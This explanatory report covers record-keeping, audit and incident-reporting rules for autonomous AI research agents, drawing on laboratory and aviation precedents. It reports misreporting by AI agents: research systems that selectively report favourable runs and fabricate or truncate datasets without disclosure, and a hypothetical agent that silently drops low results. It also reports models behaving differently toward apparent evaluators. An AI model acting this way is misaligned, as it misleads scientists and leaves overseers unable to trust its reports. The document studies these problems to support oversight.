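# Logs, Outside Access and Incident Reports: Rules for Auditing Autonomous AI Systems Used in Research

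## What the rules demand, and which AI systems do research

Laboratories, airlines and banks have long had to keep records of their work, show those records to outsiders and report serious failures. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have begun to place similar duties on the people who build and use AI. Some of these AI systems now do research. They write code, plan experiments, run instruments and interpret the results, often with nobody watching. The rules, in force or proposed, require the owner of the system to keep a log of its decisions, give outsiders access to it, and report incidents.

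Most of these systems are AI agents. A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph or code. An agent is a model that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a pipetting robot, and that chooses and carries out its own steps. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that an agent works with limited human oversight. An autonomous research system is one or more agents that plan, run or interpret research while people review few of the individual steps. Other programs usually send requests to a model and receive its answers through an application programming interface (API).

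### The three duties

A decision log is a time-stamped record of an agent's inputs, actions, tool calls (the requests it sends to other programs or to instruments), approvals and results. A transcript is the full text of one run, including any reasoning the model writes while working towards an answer.

With black-box access, an outsider sees only a model's inputs and outputs, much as an ordinary API customer does. White-box access adds the internal workings, such as the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers have run experiments to test how much this helps. Auditors may need more than either kind of access. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." In Chiodo's view, an auditor with a million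 documents gets no more done than one with none.

The reporting duty obliges the owner to tell an authority, usually by a deadline, about events that the law defines as incidents.

Each duty depends on the one before. An auditor who has access to a model but no logs can test it, for example by giving it a hundred laboratory tasks and counting how often it leaves out a bad result. But the auditor cannot reconstruct what the agent did on a particular day, because the same model can answer the same request differently, the developer may have replaced it since, and the instrument readings that prompted its choices are gone. Tests can also mislead. Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that frontier models behaved differently depending on the identity that researchers presented to them, and gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI companies.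 The effects were small on average, but an auditor is the kind of user who might trigger them.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether logs help detect faults in research done by AI systems. They gave two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, an invented classification task that the underlying models could not have seen in training. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the runs that came out well. Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, which inflates results. Both also sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the finished paper. The researchers then had a language model look for the faults. It classified 51% of cases correctly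 from the paper alone, close to chance, and 74% with the logs and code. These figures come from two 2025 systems doing machine-learning research and may not carry over to a chemistry laboratory, but the reason for the gap should still apply, since a finished paper seldom contains the runs its author left out.

Reporting depends on logs and access, because a company can report only what it has noticed, and an authority needs records to check the report. Sometimes a victim or a passer-by notices first. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. Whether a reporting duty would cover such an event depends on how the law defines an incident. Only the logs could show how many similar events never came to light.

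### Three settings

Agents do research in three kinds of place, and the people who hold the records differ in each.

AI developers use agents to help build their next models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday; before June, its agents had run for less total time than its staff had worked. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and in the previous six months they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company paused part of its training after the July 2026 breach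 of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

All of these numbers come from OpenAI, which says they cover most, but not all, of its agent use. With three agent-days of work for every human day, the staff could not read every transcript even if they did nothing else. Any check on this work will have to rely on samples or other software.

In scientific and drug laboratories, agents plan experiments and operate instruments. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced one such project in February, a joint effort with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make proteins more cheaply without living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system designed and ran experiments, analyzed the results and generated new hypotheses, and that it cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best earlier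 result. R&D World reported that the system ran 36,000 experiments over six months with minimal human intervention. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautioned that the AI was not solely responsible for the gains. One purpose of a log is to show which work the AI did and which work people did.

Here two companies hold the records, because one owns the model and the other owns the robots. The model also writes some of the records. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) quotes Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, as saying that the "really wild moment" was first seeing a notebook entry by the model. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes a Google prototype that takes a different approach. The prototype's software keeps video and action logs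 of the robot at work, so researchers can trace a run without relying on the agent's own account.

Universities and other researchers mostly rent their models from developers. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory built at the Institute of Science Tokyo in which agents served as proposer, principal investigator, computational researcher, experimentalist, manager and reviewer. Human researchers assembled the apparatus and set the safety limits. The agents then chose a question about quantum spins in diamond, derived a theoretical answer and tested it. Their first main run met all ten accuracy criteria the agents had fixed beforehand, but the principal-investigator agent ruled it inconclusive because separate control measurements had failed. The signal had risen by 7.6% over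 the morning, with a further step of 2.9% at 11:48, when a member of the laboratory switched on the room lights. The agents changed the measurement protocol, kept the same criteria and repeated the experiment, which then passed.

That is close to what a careful human group would do, and Mansouri and colleagues can show it because they have timed records of the signal and of each verdict. An outside auditor would still have had to collect the evidence from several places. The raw photon counts stayed on the instrument computer, the principal-investigator agent judged the measurements from written reports, and the final reviewer agents received only the manuscript. The models came from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, so an auditor with access to only one company could have examined only part of the system. Other universities are building similar laboratories. *AI scientist autonomously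 generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast.

Which law applies also depends on the setting. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act. But most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and it exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. The American state laws of 2025 and 2026 mainly address frontier developers, the companies that train models above a computing threshold. A university that rents a frontier model is therefore in a different legal position from the company that trained it, even when both use it for the same work.

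### Evaluation, audit, inspection and investigation

People often use "audit" for any outside review of an AI system, which obscures large differences in what outsiders may see and who is told what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. It defines an audit as examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. For an agent in a laboratory, an evaluation would measure how often agents of this type discard unwelcome results, while an audit would check whether this laboratory followed its own rule on discarding them.

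Inspection and accident investigation are older practices from outside AI. An inspector works for the state and checks compliance with the law. An investigator starts from something that has gone wrong and works back to the causes.

| | Who commissions it | Who pays | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer, or an outside institute with the developer's agreement | The developer, or the institute's funders | The developer, and the public if either side publishes |
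| Audit | Usually the company under audit, by choice or because a law requires it | Usually the same company | The company, and anyone the contract or the law names |
| Government inspection | A public authority, using powers that a statute gives it | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The authority and the company, sometimes the public |
| Accident investigation | A public board, or the organisation that suffered or caused the accident | Taxpayers, or the organisation that hires the investigators | The public, if a board investigates; otherwise the client first |

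A company can refuse an evaluation, or an audit that no law requires, but it cannot lawfully refuse an inspector who has a statutory right of entry. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information usually do so under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

A September 2026 proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not fit neatly in the table. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside frontier companies, with the right to publish and nearly the same access as the companies' own risk teams. Krywko reports that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. The evaluators would have more access than most outsiders get now, but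 only by invitation. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, so two firms could do very different amounts of work at the same company and both call the result an audit.

### One night in a laboratory

Research with no people in the room is already routine in some places. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make and test new materials past midnight and a sleeping graduate student gets an alert when a rack jams.

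Suppose a laboratory leaves an agent to compare two recipes, A and B, for making a protein. From 20:00 to 06:00 a robot runs 200 experiments, one every three minutes, alternating between the recipes. Each run includes a control, a sample whose yield the laboratory already knows. The agent drops 12 runs as failed. After run 124 it doubles the mixing time, its only change to the protocol. In the morning the staff read in a short summary that recipe B yields 10% more protein than recipe A.

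The 12 dropped runs could account for most of that advantage. Suppose recipe A averaged 1.00 gram per litre over its 100 runs. All 12 dropped runs used recipe B, and the 88 remaining B runs averaged 1.10. If the dropped runs averaged 0.40, recipe B's average over all 100 runs is (88 × 1.10 + 12 × 0.40) / 100, or about 1.02, and its lead shrinks from 10% to under 2%. If a blocked pipette spoiled those 12 samples, the agent was right to drop them and 10% is the better figure. If it dropped them because their results were low, the finding is close to worthless, yet the morning summary would be the same in both cases.

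A log entry for the protocol change might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 02:14:07 | Separates runs 1–124 from runs 125–200 |
| Actor | Research agent 2, with the version of its model and of its instructions | Identifies what to test later, even if the developer has since updated the model |
| Input | Controls in runs 119–124 yielded 8% less than in runs 1–6 | Shows what information the agent had |
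| Action | Mixing time raised from 30 to 60 seconds, from run 125 | Lets another laboratory repeat the work |
| Stated reason | "Incomplete mixing suspected" | Gives a claim to check against the data; it may not be the real cause of the choice |
| Tool call | Command to the robot, and the robot's reply: "accepted" | Ties the agent's decision to a physical event |
| Approval | None; the laboratory manager's limits of 30 October allow 20 to 90 seconds | Names the person who gave the agent this freedom |
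| Result | Added at 02:33: controls in runs 125–130 within 1% of runs 1–6 | Shows whether the change worked |
| Check code | A number computed from this entry and the one before it | Exposes later edits |

Each of the 12 dropped runs needs its own entry, and the most important detail in it is whether the agent marked the run as failed before or after it read the yield. The Tokyo agents dealt with the same problem by fixing their predictions and criteria before they analysed the results that would test them.

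An auditor would first check whether the laboratory had a written rule for dropping a run, and whether the agent applied it to all 200 runs or only to those with low yields. The auditor would also compare the log with the robot's separate record of its movements, to see whether 200 starts match 200 entries, and would ask who had permission to edit either one.

A regulator would care less about which recipe won than about whether anything that night counted as an incident, whether the agent stayed within its limits, and who is responsible for those limits. It would also ask where the result went next, particularly if it went into an application to sell a drug. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) raises that worry about an agent that made a small error and carried on, so the next decision might be based on a wrong answer. If other laboratories run the same model with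 the same instructions, the regulator would want their logs too.

A rival scientist would want the raw measurements from every run, including the 12, together with both versions of the protocol and the analysis code. A dispute over the A-Lab's results shows why. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials on its own, and outsiders questioned both the identification of the compounds and their novelty. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, reports that the A-Lab team rechecked the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand. The team removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the system's training data. Of the 40 successes that remained, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives the corrected tally as 36 of 57 targets in 17 days. A perfect log of the robots' actions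 would not have settled the dispute, which was about what the diffraction patterns meant and what was already in the training data.

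## Laboratory records and inspections since the 1970s

Regulators who approve drugs and pesticides rarely repeat the safety tests themselves. They rely on reports from the manufacturer or a laboratory it has hired. A report can look sound even when the experiment was careless or never took place, and the main American rules on laboratory records date from a scandal over such reports.

### Industrial Bio-Test and the rules of 1978

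In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, or between 35% and 40% of all tests by private US laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent an expert to the site because of mistakes and inconsistencies in the data. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a short history from an association of research-quality professionals, reports that the expert found animals in unhealthy conditions, incomplete safety data and records that staff had made up entirely.

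The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered some pesticides on the basis of IBT's data. When it announced its own laboratory standards in 1983, EPA acknowledged that many of these products needed lengthy retesting. In October of that year, a federal court in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and of making false statements to the government. RQA reports that a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories.

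The FDA proposed its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in 1976 (Peterson, *FDA GLP Regulations*) and issued the final version on 22 December 1978. The agency explains that its inspectors had found studies that did not follow acceptable practice, so the data were not always good enough to show that a product was safe.

### How Good Laboratory Practice works

The GLP rules (Title 21, Part 58 of the Code of Federal Regulations) cover laboratory and animal studies of the safety of FDA-regulated products. They leave the choice of method largely to the scientists. Most of the provisions concern who is responsible for a study and what evidence of it must be kept.

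Each study has a study director, a named scientist with overall responsibility for the work, the interpretation and the report. Only one person can hold the role, so nobody can later claim that a decision was someone else's. The director signs, dates and explains every change to the approved protocol, and signs the final report.

A quality assurance unit, whose members must have no part in the study, inspects the work in progress and compares the final report with the raw data. It also keeps a master schedule of every study in the laboratory, which makes it harder to drop a study with an unwelcome result and hide that it existed. The FDA can read the unit's written procedures and ask managers to certify that the inspections happen. It does not routinely read the unit's findings, because staff who expected the government to read their criticisms might tone them down.

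Raw data are the original worksheets, notes and instrument records needed to reconstruct the study and evaluate the report. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the first version readable and add a reason, a date and a signature. When the study ends, everything goes into an archive with a named person in charge. The laboratory must usually keep this material until five years after the results go to the FDA or two years after the FDA approves the product, whichever comes first.

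FDA inspectors may enter a laboratory at reasonable times and copy its records. If the laboratory turns them away, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. A company that has spent years on a drug needs the FDA to consider its studies, so inspectors rarely have to force their way in.

These rules made fabrication harder, since a forger now has to invent worksheets, instrument files and signatures that agree with one another, but they did not end it. In March 1991 the EPA announced an investigation of Craven Laboratories, a Texas company, for allegedly falsifying test data that chemical firms had used to win approval of pesticides. ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of industry testing, cites both frauds in arguing that governments should have set up an independent testing system, and adds that GLP does not guarantee the scientific quality of a study.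 It is right about quality, because an inspector can confirm that the laboratory dosed 50 rats as the protocol required without asking whether 50 rats were enough. The same limit would apply to audits of research agents. Some of the faults that Luo and colleagues looked for, such as choosing an easy benchmark, can be in the plan itself, and an agent could follow such a plan and record every step accurately.

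### Electronic records and ALCOA

Correcting a paper notebook in ink leaves a visible trace, but typing a new number into a spreadsheet may not. In 1997 the FDA issued 21 CFR Part 11, which applies when a company electronically keeps any record that other FDA rules require.

Under Part 11 a company must validate its software by showing through documented tests that it works as intended and can reveal altered records. The company must also limit access to authorised people. The system must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every operator action that creates, changes or deletes data, and no change may hide the earlier entry. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature must belong to one person, whose identity the company has to check, and must not be transferable to another record. In 2003 the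 FDA announced that it would not normally enforce some of these requirements, including parts of those on validation and audit trails, but companies still had to obey the older rules on the records themselves.

Part 11 is awkward to apply to an AI agent because a program can hold an account but isn't an individual who can sign. If the agent works through a scientist's login, the audit trail will list the scientist as the author of changes he or she never saw.

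In the 1990s, FDA staff began summarizing the qualities of a good record as ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Regulators later added four more and called the longer list ALCOA+. The table applies each term to the overnight experiment with two protein recipes, in which an agent dropped 12 of 200 runs.

| Quality | What an inspector would ask about that night |
|---|---|
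| Attributable | Which agent and model version made each change, and who had authorised it? |
| Legible | Can a person read the entry without the developer's own software? |
| Contemporaneous | Did the system write the entry at 02:14, or compose it for the morning summary? |
| Original | Does the laboratory hold the instrument's own file, or only figures that the agent copied from it? |
| Accurate | Does the mixing time in the log match what the robot did? |
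| Complete | Are all 200 runs there? |
| Consistent | Do the clocks of the robot, the instrument and the agent agree? |
| Enduring | Will the files still open in five years? |
| Available | Can the inspector search and copy them on the day of the visit? |

A laboratory could pass all nine and still have made a poor decision about the 12 runs, but an inspector would then have the evidence to say so.

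### Europe's new draft on computer systems

The most detailed recent text on these matters applies to drug factories. Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines, covers computers. The current version dates from 2011. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates, published a much longer draft for comment. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported in April that the drafting group had sorted around 2,900 comments and hoped to finish reviewing them over the summer. The work plan in GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans for the EU GMP guide* sets a target of the last quarter of 2026. Scilife, a software vendor, notes that the 2011 version applies until a new one takes effect.

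PIC/S's draft *Annex 11* requires the system to record each change as it happens, including who made it, the old and new values, the time and the reason. No user may edit this audit trail. Only an administrator with no part in the manufacturing work may switch it off, and doing so must create an entry. An agent with administrator rights over its own log would breach that provision, even if the log had technical protections. Someone who took no part in the work then reviews the trail, normally before the batch leaves the factory. Because reviewing every entry may not be effective, *Annex 11* directs reviewers to the riskiest changes, including omissions and repeated activities, and encourages them to use software to help.

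The draft's wording leaves a gap for AI agents because it calls for an audit trail of "all manual user interactions". The system must log a technician doubling the mixing time, but if an agent makes the same change through an API, a company could argue that the interaction was not manual. An inspector could respond by citing the glossary's wider definition of an audit trail, which covers any creation, modification or deletion of an electronic record and does not mention users. The final text could close this gap by treating an agent as a user with its own account. The draft already treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity, unless they are read-only.

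Its rules on suppliers would affect any company that rents a model. The manufacturer remains fully responsible when a supplier runs the system. Their contract must provide for audits of the supplier, support during government inspections, and testing of new versions by the manufacturer before release. An ordinary API subscription may not include any of these terms.

### Annex 22 and generative models

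A second draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, deals with AI in medicines manufacturing and is far stricter about which models a company may use. In critical applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it allows only models that no longer learn and that always give the same output for the same input. It explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models from these applications. A frozen image classifier that rejects cracked tablets could therefore qualify, but a research agent that runs on a large language model could not. In non-critical applications, a company could use generative models if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose.

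The draft distinguishes between static and dynamic models, but an agent that keeps notes from earlier runs does not clearly fit either category. Its weights stay fixed while its behaviour changes with the notes.

For the models it does allow, the draft requires companies to write acceptance criteria before testing begins, log which data they use for testing and how many times they use it, and fully justify leaving out any test data. These provisions target the kind of selective reporting that Luo and colleagues found. However, they apply to testing the model and would not directly govern an agent's decision to discard laboratory measurements.

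The exclusion of generative models may not last. Paris reports that many commenters opposed banning a technology outright and preferred rules that depend on the use, the controls and the level of oversight. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The questions for the experts, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, included how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect fabricated data and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

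Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, thinks lifting the ban would change little because language models could not meet the draft's other requirements. A company must show that its test data was not used in training, but the buyer of a commercial model doesn't know what data it was trained on. The company must also examine which features of the input led to a decision, and a language model's explanation may be generated afterwards without reflecting how the decision was made. The first obstacle looks smaller than Drapeau suggests, since the draft also accepts test data collected after training. The second is serious, especially for an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a night.

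Human review is the usual remedy, but reviewers who see one output at a time cannot see a pattern across hundreds. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an anecdotal example of a drug company whose AI tool sorted manufacturing problems by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company later compared several months of results, it noticed that one site had never received a "high" rating. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing plant and relied on words like "sterile", but this site did packaging.

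As of 4 November 2026, Annex 22 was still a draft. In February, the EMA had told companies to expect the final text by the end of the year. By June, according to the EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), the expected date had moved to early 2027.

### What the FDA has issued on AI

The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) sorts models by risk instead of by type. It sets out seven steps. The company defines the question the model is to answer, defines the model's exact role, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. According to the Digital Medicine Society's summary, risk combines the model's influence relative to other evidence with the consequences of a wrong decision. An agent that alone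 decided which animals to leave out of a toxicity analysis would rank high on both, but it would have less influence if it suggested exclusions for two toxicologists to check.

So a company could in principle use a generative model in a critical step, if it had the evidence. But the draft covers only models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and leaves out drug discovery, where research agents do most of their pharmaceutical work. It is not binding, and the FDA lists it as draft guidance issued on 7 January 2025.

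Later documents have added little on laboratories. In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA published ten principles for AI in drug development, which Al-Faruque (2026) describes in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*. An August discussion paper on generative AI concerns patient care, as Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*. More guidance may take a while because, as Bilodeau (2026) found in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, high-level departures had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Following an executive order, the FDA now calls AI "Super Intelligence" and collects the documents under that name (FDA, 2026).

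### The overnight experiment under these rules

GLP would not apply to the comparison of recipes A and B, because the rules cover safety studies and exempt exploratory work, such as a search for a better yield. The rules would apply if the same 200 runs had been part of a safety study for the FDA.

The laboratory would have to keep the measurements from all 200 runs, the protocol, the record of the change at run 125 and the audit trail. It is less clear whether it must also keep the agent's transcript. Raw data include whatever someone needs to reconstruct the study, so there is a strong case for counting the transcript if it holds the only evidence of why the agent dropped 12 runs, and a cautious laboratory would archive it.

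The study director would sign the protocol before the study and the report after it. If the protocol allowed any mixing time from 20 to 90 seconds, the agent's change from 30 to 60 seconds complied with it, and a log entry would be enough. If the protocol fixed the time at 30 seconds, the change was a deviation, which the agent has no power to approve. The laboratory could wake the director at 02:14, or program the agent to stop and wait. It could also let the agent continue and have the director document the deviation and judge its effect in the morning, but by then 76 runs would have used the new setting.

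GLP allows a laboratory to exclude the 12 runs from the average, but the laboratory must keep them and the report must describe any circumstances that may have affected the quality of the data. When the quality assurance unit checked the report against the raw data, it would find 200 measurements but an average based on 188, and would ask why. Drug manufacturers face stricter rules and must investigate an unexplained failure before setting the result aside. The draft of Annex 22 would bar a language-model agent from deciding to set a result aside if the decision affected data integrity in a critical process.

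### Research outside the rules

These rules don't cover most research. When the FDA held three briefings on them in May 1979, the audience came from 149 laboratories of companies that sponsor studies, 68 contract laboratories, 10 government laboratories and only 19 university laboratories (about 8% of the total), according to the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979). A chemist looking for a new catalyst, a biotechnology company screening its first thousand proteins, or an AI developer whose agents are testing ways to train the next model has no legal duty to appoint a study director or a quality assurance unit. In June 2026, the EMA's data steering group was still discussing whether to extend European regulators' AI guidance to laboratory and animal studies.

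American federal grants generally require academic scientists to keep records for three years after the final financial report, and since 2023 the National Institutes of Health has also required a plan for managing and sharing data. These conditions do not normally require an audit trail, and nobody routinely inspects the notebooks.

The remaining check is the procedure for research misconduct. For work funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, the rules are in 42 CFR Part 93. They define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error. Falsification includes omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research, so dropping 12 low results to improve an average could qualify. The procedure starts only when the university receives an allegation. The university must then secure the relevant records promptly.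 If an investigation follows, it can find misconduct only if it establishes that someone departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

An agent cannot be accused of misconduct, and the scientist who relied on the morning summary did not know about the 12 runs, so a finding against the scientist would have to rest on recklessness. The version of the rules that universities have had to follow since January 2026 defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Because there is published evidence that AI research systems report selectively, a scientist who never looks at the logs will find it harder to claim ignorance of the risk. But the university would still need the logs to prove what the agent did, and if the laboratory's software deletes them after 30 days, they may be gone before the university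 can secure them.

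## Flight recorders, near-miss reports and resident inspectors

Aviation investigators have also lost evidence because a recorder erased it too soon. In July 2017, the crew of an Air Canada airliner approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. They descended to 100 feet and passed over two other aircraft before climbing away. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio and overwrote the pilots' conversation before the airline's managers learned how serious the event was.

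That case eventually led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the US, to issue *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* in February 2026. The rule raises the minimum recording time to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, had listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and by January 2024 it had found at least 14 more.

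### Flight recorders

American regulators needed three attempts to make flight recorders compulsory. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote its first rule after a series of crashes in the early 1940s, but dropped it in 1944 because wartime shortages had delayed the device. It issued a second rule in 1947 and withdrew it a year later because nobody had yet built a suitable recorder. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) dates the first lasting rule to 1957. That rule covered airliners of more than 12,500 pounds that flew above 25,000 feet, and required them to record altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time.

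Early flight recorders scratched lines on metal foil that moved six inches an hour, so a whole accident could fit into a tenth of an inch of foil. Most sat near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where crashes and fires often ruined them. Regulators had them moved towards the tail and raised the crash standards. By 2006 a recorder had to survive a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, half an hour in a flame at 1,100°C and 30 days in seawater.

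The list of measurements grew more slowly. The FAA repeatedly refused investigators' requests for more data, usually because of the cost. Then two Boeing 737s crashed, at Colorado Springs and near Pittsburgh, and the recorders could not show directly whether the pilots or a fault had moved the rudder. A 1997 rule therefore required recorders to capture both the pilots' control inputs and the resulting movements of the control surfaces. Airliners built after August 2002 must record 88 parameters, including engine thrust, autopilot status, cockpit warnings and the force on the controls. The log of the protein experiment needs to include the robot's reply beside the agent's command for the same reason.

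A flight recorder also has to keep working when the aircraft's other systems fail. In 1998 Swissair Flight 111 caught fire and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people aboard. Both recorders had stopped nearly six minutes before the crash. American and Canadian investigators asked for voice recorders with their own ten-minute power supply. The FAA agreed within weeks but did not publish a proposed rule until February 2005. If a laboratory stores an agent's log on the computer the agent is using, a single failure could likewise stop both the computer and the log.

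After an accident, the NTSB normally takes the recorders to its own laboratory. Federal law bars it from releasing cockpit audio, although it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. The FAA may not use a voice recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence. Pilots still objected to the 25-hour rule. Some feared that crews would speak less freely, and others that investigators would hear conversations from earlier, unrelated flights. The FAA decided that the safety benefit outweighed these concerns, but conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back.

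### Who investigates a crash

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, and moved the board out in 1974. The department writes safety rules and runs parts of the transport system, so it may be partly at fault for a crash. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that an investigating agency must be "totally separate and independent" from any other.

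The board determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it cannot change rules or fine anyone. By August 2024, recipients had carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations the board had closed. That is a good record for an agency that cannot enforce its recommendations, but the figure excludes those still open, and the Swissair case shows how long even a willing regulator can take to act.

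The NTSB has about 400 employees and handles some 2,000 aviation cases a year, plus another 500 in other kinds of transport. It manages this by borrowing experts from the companies under investigation, as the NTSB's *The Party System* describes. The investigator in charge chooses the "parties" from organisations whose staff, products or activities played a part in the accident, such as the airline and the engine manufacturer. Only the FAA has a right to join. The parties' engineers work in groups, each under an NTSB investigator, and help examine the wreckage and establish the facts.

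NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which every participant from a company must sign, sets the terms:

- A party may not withhold any relevant information from the NTSB.
- Lawyers, insurers and people who represent claimants may not take part.
- Participants may not pass information to colleagues outside the investigation without permission.
- A party that disobeys instructions or harms the investigation can lose its place.

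Group members sign the field notes and can record objections in them. NTSB staff then analyse the facts and write the report without the parties, although each party may submit its own proposed findings for the public file.

The arrangement lets the manufacturer see the evidence early, so it can fix a dangerous part before the final report. But the manufacturer will probably also be sued over the accident. *Safety in the Skies*, a study that the research institute RAND did for the NTSB at the end of the 1990s, warned that parties facing lawsuits have a conflict of interest. The board responds by controlling who joins and doing the analysis without them. That only works if the board has enough experts of its own to notice when a company's engineers leave something out.

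An inquiry into a research agent would depend on the developer in the same way, since often only the developer knows how it trained the model. The United States has no such board for AI, and outsiders investigated OpenAI without one after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

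The FAA decided to collect such reports and asked NASA to run the system, because pilots were more likely to confide in an agency that could not punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, may report a hazard or a mistake, such as a near collision, a confusing chart or a faulty repair. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards any report of one to the authorities with the reporter's name still on it.

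The reward for reporting is limited immunity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a person who broke a rule escapes a fine or a suspended licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she learned of it or should have.

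The FAA may still record the violation if it hears of it from another source. It may not use the report itself as evidence.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They can phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, removes other identifying details and eventually destroys the original. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts whoever can correct it but cannot make them act. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

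In its early days the system received about 400 reports a month. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* estimates that it now receives about 126,000 a year. About 107,000 of these come through airlines, which run their own reporting schemes and pass on copies. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

The evidence suggests but does not prove that these measures improve safety. NASA credits its near-miss reporting system with contributing to several changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. There is no otherwise similar country without such a system to use as a comparison.

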